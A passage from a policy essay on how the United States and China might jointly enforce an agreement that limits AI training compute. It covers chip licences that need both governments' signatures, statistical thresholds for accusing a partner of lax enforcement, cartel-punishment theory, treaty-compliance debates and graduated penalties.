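Longer licences would give the partners more time to settle a dispute, but they would also help a forbidden project that took over a running data centre. With 1,600 chips and a 30-day licence, such a project could do four times the banned amount of training. Petrie's design also resets the counter when the power fails, so a data centre would need both governments' approval to restart after an ordinary power cut.

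Accidents could be just as harmful. If one government lost every copy of its key, all the chips that needed it would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each extra copy is another one a thief could steal.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that small clusters and approved programs could keep running without a licence. Hospitals might then keep their AI services during a dispute while large training runs stopped. They admit this would be technically very challenging, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permanent permissions later.

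A third key would help with both dangers in the table. If a group of other states held it and chips needed any two of the three signatures, neither partner alone could license a client or disable its rival's chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that with three approvers, two can act together against the third. China might expect the group to side with the United States, and the United States might fear that it would side with China.

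The partners could also require both signatures only for chips exported to third countries, and let each government license the chips on its own soil. Neither could then shut down the other's domestic computing, so rivals might agree to this version. Inspections would still check whether each partner kept to the agreement at home. A partner could cheat by smuggling out chips set up for home use and licensing them itself, but smugglers without that help would still get chips that didn't work.

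## How much doubt can a joint enforcement pact tolerate?

Chips that need both governments' permission are years away. Under a pact signed sooner, each partner would have to judge the other's enforcement by signs of laxity that even a diligent partner sometimes shows. Waiting for certainty would mean never acting, but acting on every bad sign would cause constant quarrels, so the partners would have to agree in advance how much evidence justifies each response.

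### Choosing a threshold

Suppose each partner reviews the other's enforcement every month and marks it good or bad, based on random container checks, replies to case referrals and black-market prices. A diligent partner gets a bad mark in 20% of months through bad luck, and a shirking one in 50%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the months are independent. If *p* is the chance of a bad mark in any month, the probability of exactly *k* bad marks in a year is C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* months out of 12.

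| Bad months needed before acting | Shirkers caught in a year | Diligent partners wrongly accused in a year | Diligent partners wrongly accused at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 98% | 44% | Over 99% |
| 4 or more | 93% | 21% | 90% |
| 5 or more | 81% | 7% | 53% |
| 6 or more | 61% | 2% | 18% |

Exactly four bad months are slightly more likely from a diligent partner than from a shirking one (13% against 12%), but exactly five are 3.6 times as likely from a shirker. If shirking and diligence are equally likely to begin with, and the two errors do equal harm, the best threshold for accusing a partner is therefore five bad months. The threshold rises to six if a wrongful accusation does five times as much harm as a missed shirker, and falls to three if a missed shirker does five times as much harm as a wrongful accusation.

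The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how common shirking is. If only one partner in ten shirks, 45% of the accusations made at a threshold of five will be against diligent partners.

The risk of one catastrophic project can sharply lower the best threshold for accusing a partner. Suppose a year of undetected shirking normally does as much harm as a wrongful accusation, and call that amount 1 unit. Now add a 2% chance that the shirking lets a third party finish a project that does 1,000 times as much harm. Undetected shirking then does 21 units of harm on average, and the best threshold falls to two bad months. A government using that threshold would accuse 73% of diligent partners every year, and nobody would take its accusations seriously.

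But a wrongful accusation could also lead to catastrophe if the accused partner left the pact and both governments stopped policing. If a wrongful accusation added the same 2% chance of the same disaster, each error would carry a loss of 21 and the best threshold would again be five. The danger of a catastrophic project is a good reason to respond early only if the response is mild enough not to break the pact.

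More data would reduce both errors. Over two years, a threshold of nine bad months would catch 92% of shirkers and accuse only 4% of diligent partners. But two years is a long wait when the firm imagined at the start needs only about a week for its forbidden training run. And if the count restarted every January, a shirker could neglect enforcement until it had four bad months, then behave until the new year. Counting the latest 12 months instead would make that harder.

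### Why an honest partner must sometimes pay

At any of these thresholds, a diligent partner will eventually fall short in some year through bad luck. Excusing that failure would remove the partner's reason to keep enforcing the agreement, even if everyone believes it did its job and excusing it seems fair.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price could mean somebody cheated or just customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then resume the cartel.

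In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They go through with the costly price war anyway, because if they skipped it, a firm could overproduce without risking anything, and the cartel would fall apart. The cartel holds only if the extra profit from producing a little more is no greater than the expected loss from making a price war more likely.

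In Green and Porter's example, the weekly price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one price war a year. Porter had estimated similar figures for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars keep the cartel going, although economists had usually seen them as a sign that a cartel was failing.

The same reasoning gives a minimum penalty for the pact. In the earlier example of two partners seizing chips, shirking left a partner 4 better off. With a threshold of five bad months, shirking raises the chance of a penalty from 7.3% to 80.6%, about 73 percentage points. A penalty of *L* therefore deters shirking only if 0.73*L* is at least 4, so *L* must be at least 5.5. A diligent partner would still incur this penalty about once every 14 years, losing an average of 0.4 a year.

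With a threshold of six, the penalty would have to rise to 6.7, but a diligent partner would incur it so rarely that its average penalty would fall to 0.13 a year. Rare, heavy penalties therefore burden diligent partners less than frequent, light ones. The economist Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), argues more generally that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is usually less efficient, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well.

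That result depends on knowing the error rates, and nobody knows them for AI enforcement. If a diligent partner really had bad months 30% of the time instead of 20%, the threshold of six would penalise it in 12% of years instead of 2%. If the penalty were heavy, that could drive the partner out of the pact.

Penalties between nuclear-armed rivals would also need limits that a cartel's penalties don't. A cartel can punish cheating with a price war, which costs the firms some profit and ends on schedule. If the United States and China punished each other by suspending their joint policing, forbidden projects could go ahead undetected during the suspension. It would be safer to delay the offender's new chip deliveries or to have it pay into a fund that neither government controls. The penalty should take effect under an agreed formula, end on a fixed date and exclude anything military.

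Even so, an American president might have to accept a penalty in a year when both governments privately believed that American customs officers had done nothing wrong. Congress would press for retaliation, and hardliners in Beijing would do the same if the roles were reversed. The partners could make the penalty easier to accept by describing it as a response to a year's poor results, not a finding of guilt.

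The United States and China would also have to base any penalty on information that both can see. In the cartel model, every firm watches the same public price, so all of them know when a price war is due. If the United States penalised China because of secret intelligence, China couldn't tell whether the United States was following the agreed rule or just being hostile.

### Help or punishment?

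Some international lawyers would object to starting with penalties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, they say, violations happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time.

Their point about capacity applies more to enforcement than to restraint. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought supplies even from the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest.

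They compare treaties to speed limits. Police tolerate slight speeding, and treaty members likewise settle on an acceptable level of violation. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards. The United States complained for years and linked the dispute to future arms agreements, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

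Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states may have a good record of compliance because they mostly sign undemanding treaties. They imagine a school district whose orchestras rehearse 75% less after budget cuts, yet make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

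The important factor, they argue, is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

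Their best historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious interwar agreement to limit warships. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. A lack of capacity can't explain why these ships were too big.

Some evidence counts against Downs and colleagues' view. They accept that the last arms agreements of the Cold War made deep cuts without formal enforcement, but doubt these agreements count for much because the Soviet system was collapsing. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads their work as showing that states can fear punishment even when a treaty doesn't provide for it, and that this fear helped some US–Soviet agreements hold.

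A joint AI pact would be deep, because each partner would give up valuable research and quarrel with friendly governments over chips that belong to others. Relying on goodwill alone would be unwise, so Downs and colleagues have the better argument about whether the pact needs penalties. Chayes and Chayes are more useful on how to respond to the first few failures, when it is hard to tell whether a partner is unable or unwilling to enforce. The partners could offer help first, as long as they kept counting bad months while the help arrived.

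### Guatemala's labour courts

Drafters who don't want to count bad months could instead use a legal test for repeated failure. One such test has been through a full international case. Under the United States' free trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR), each member promised to enforce its own labour laws. A breach required a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" that affected trade between the members. In August 2011 the United States requested an arbitration panel to decide whether Guatemala had broken this promise, and in June 2017 the United States lost.

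The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) has several ideas worth copying. The arbitrators did not expect perfect compliance from employers. A single enforcement failure proved little, and 30 missed inspections might count as isolated if the inspectorate had handled 20,000 complaints properly. The failures had to be similar enough that they were unlikely to be random. But the United States didn't have to prove that Guatemala had failed on purpose. The same rule would help in an AI case, where intentions are usually the hardest thing to prove.

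The arbitrators found that Guatemalan courts had failed to enforce orders protecting 74 workers at eight worksites, whose employers had dismissed them for trying to bargain collectively. They called it a "close question" whether this amounted to a course of inaction, because 74 workers in about five years was a small number. The question was hard partly because they had no agreed baseline for how often a well-run court system fails, which the threshold of five bad months would provide.

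They never settled that question, because the complaint failed on trade. Avandia, a clothing maker that had dismissed all nine leaders of a new union, was the only employer proven to have gained a competitive advantage from the courts' inaction. One failure couldn't be a recurring course, and the United States hadn't proved that the other seven affected trade, so no set of failures met both conditions. A second claim, about labour inspections, failed because the United States proved only one case of neglect.

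Evidence was a problem throughout. At the rubber producer Solesa, a petition mentioned 31 workers, but the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel had court orders for only two. The United States tried to submit over 2,700 more pages after the hearing, but it was too late.

An AI pact could fail the same way if it punished neglect only when it had let chips reach a forbidden project. The complaining partner would have to prove this leakage, which is the hardest thing for it to observe. Each extra condition also makes a case less likely to succeed. A government with a 70% chance of proving each of three independent conditions would have only a 34% chance of proving all three.

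The trade agreement also excused failures that resulted from good-faith decisions about how to use limited resources. In an AI pact, the agreed minimums for staff and equipment would limit that excuse.

### Designs that need less proof

Partners can avoid such arguments by each promising actions that anyone can count. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but hardly anyone could check what captains did there. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with the oil. According to Chayes and Chayes, compliance was close to 100%, because port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks.

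For chips, the nearest equivalent to a separate tank is a lock, which works even if customs officers are lazy. Counting opened containers is a weaker substitute, because an officer can open a container without inspecting it properly. Counting would still help, because the other partner could prove that an inspection was missed without having to prove why.

Graduated responses would let the partners act on weak evidence without doing much damage if they were wrong. The table is illustrative and uses the same invented rates.

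| Bad months in a 12-month period | Response | Diligent partners that would reach this step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Written questions and an offer of money or equipment | 44% |
| 4 | A joint audit of randomly chosen closed cases | 21% |
| 5 | A three-month delay to new chip deliveries | 7% |
| 6 | A longer delay and a payment into the neutral fund | 2% |

Pearce's objection to mild punishments doesn't apply to the first two steps, because those steps are meant to gather information. Suppose a diligent partner passes the audit 90% of the time and a shirker 30%, whatever their monthly results. If the pact penalised only partners that had four bad months and then failed the audit, it would catch 65% of shirkers and penalise 2% of diligent partners. That is slightly better than waiting for six bad months, and it would usually be quicker.

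A ladder like this is far too slow for a project that is already running, so each partner also needs the right to act alone after a deadline. If the United States sent China the address of a forbidden project in a third country, and China did nothing within 48 hours, the United States could block the project's payments, sanction its suppliers and seize its shipments in American ports. It wouldn't have to show whether China had failed to act because of negligence, corruption or a lack of staff.

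World trade rules show how to stop an accused government from blocking the response to a violation. Under the old system, either side could veto a ruling. Downs and colleagues explain that the World Trade Organization reversed this, so retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. The MIRI draft is like the old system, because the United States and China can each veto a finding of violation. A better pact would let the response proceed unless both countries objected.

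Acting alone has its own dangers. The United States has imposed trade sanctions on countries it accused of breaking trade rules, and critics said the sanctions also broke the rules. Chayes and Chayes warn that any gain in compliance has to be weighed against this damage to agreed procedures. A partner might also stretch the right to act alone to cover raids on the other's territory, which could start a war. The pact should therefore list the permitted measures and limit them to trade, finance and seizures in the acting partner's ports.

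A partner could also miss deadlines on purpose and leave the work to the other. In the earlier example, a seizure was worth 10 to each partner, but the one that made it also lost 14. If the partner that missed the deadline had to compensate the other for the 14, it would end up 4 worse off, as if it had made the seizure itself. But part of the 14 comes from the quarrel with the country that wanted the goods, which is hard to price.

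Like case referrals, the right to act alone works only against projects that somebody has found, so the partners would still need the monthly reviews to judge each other's searches for undiscovered projects.
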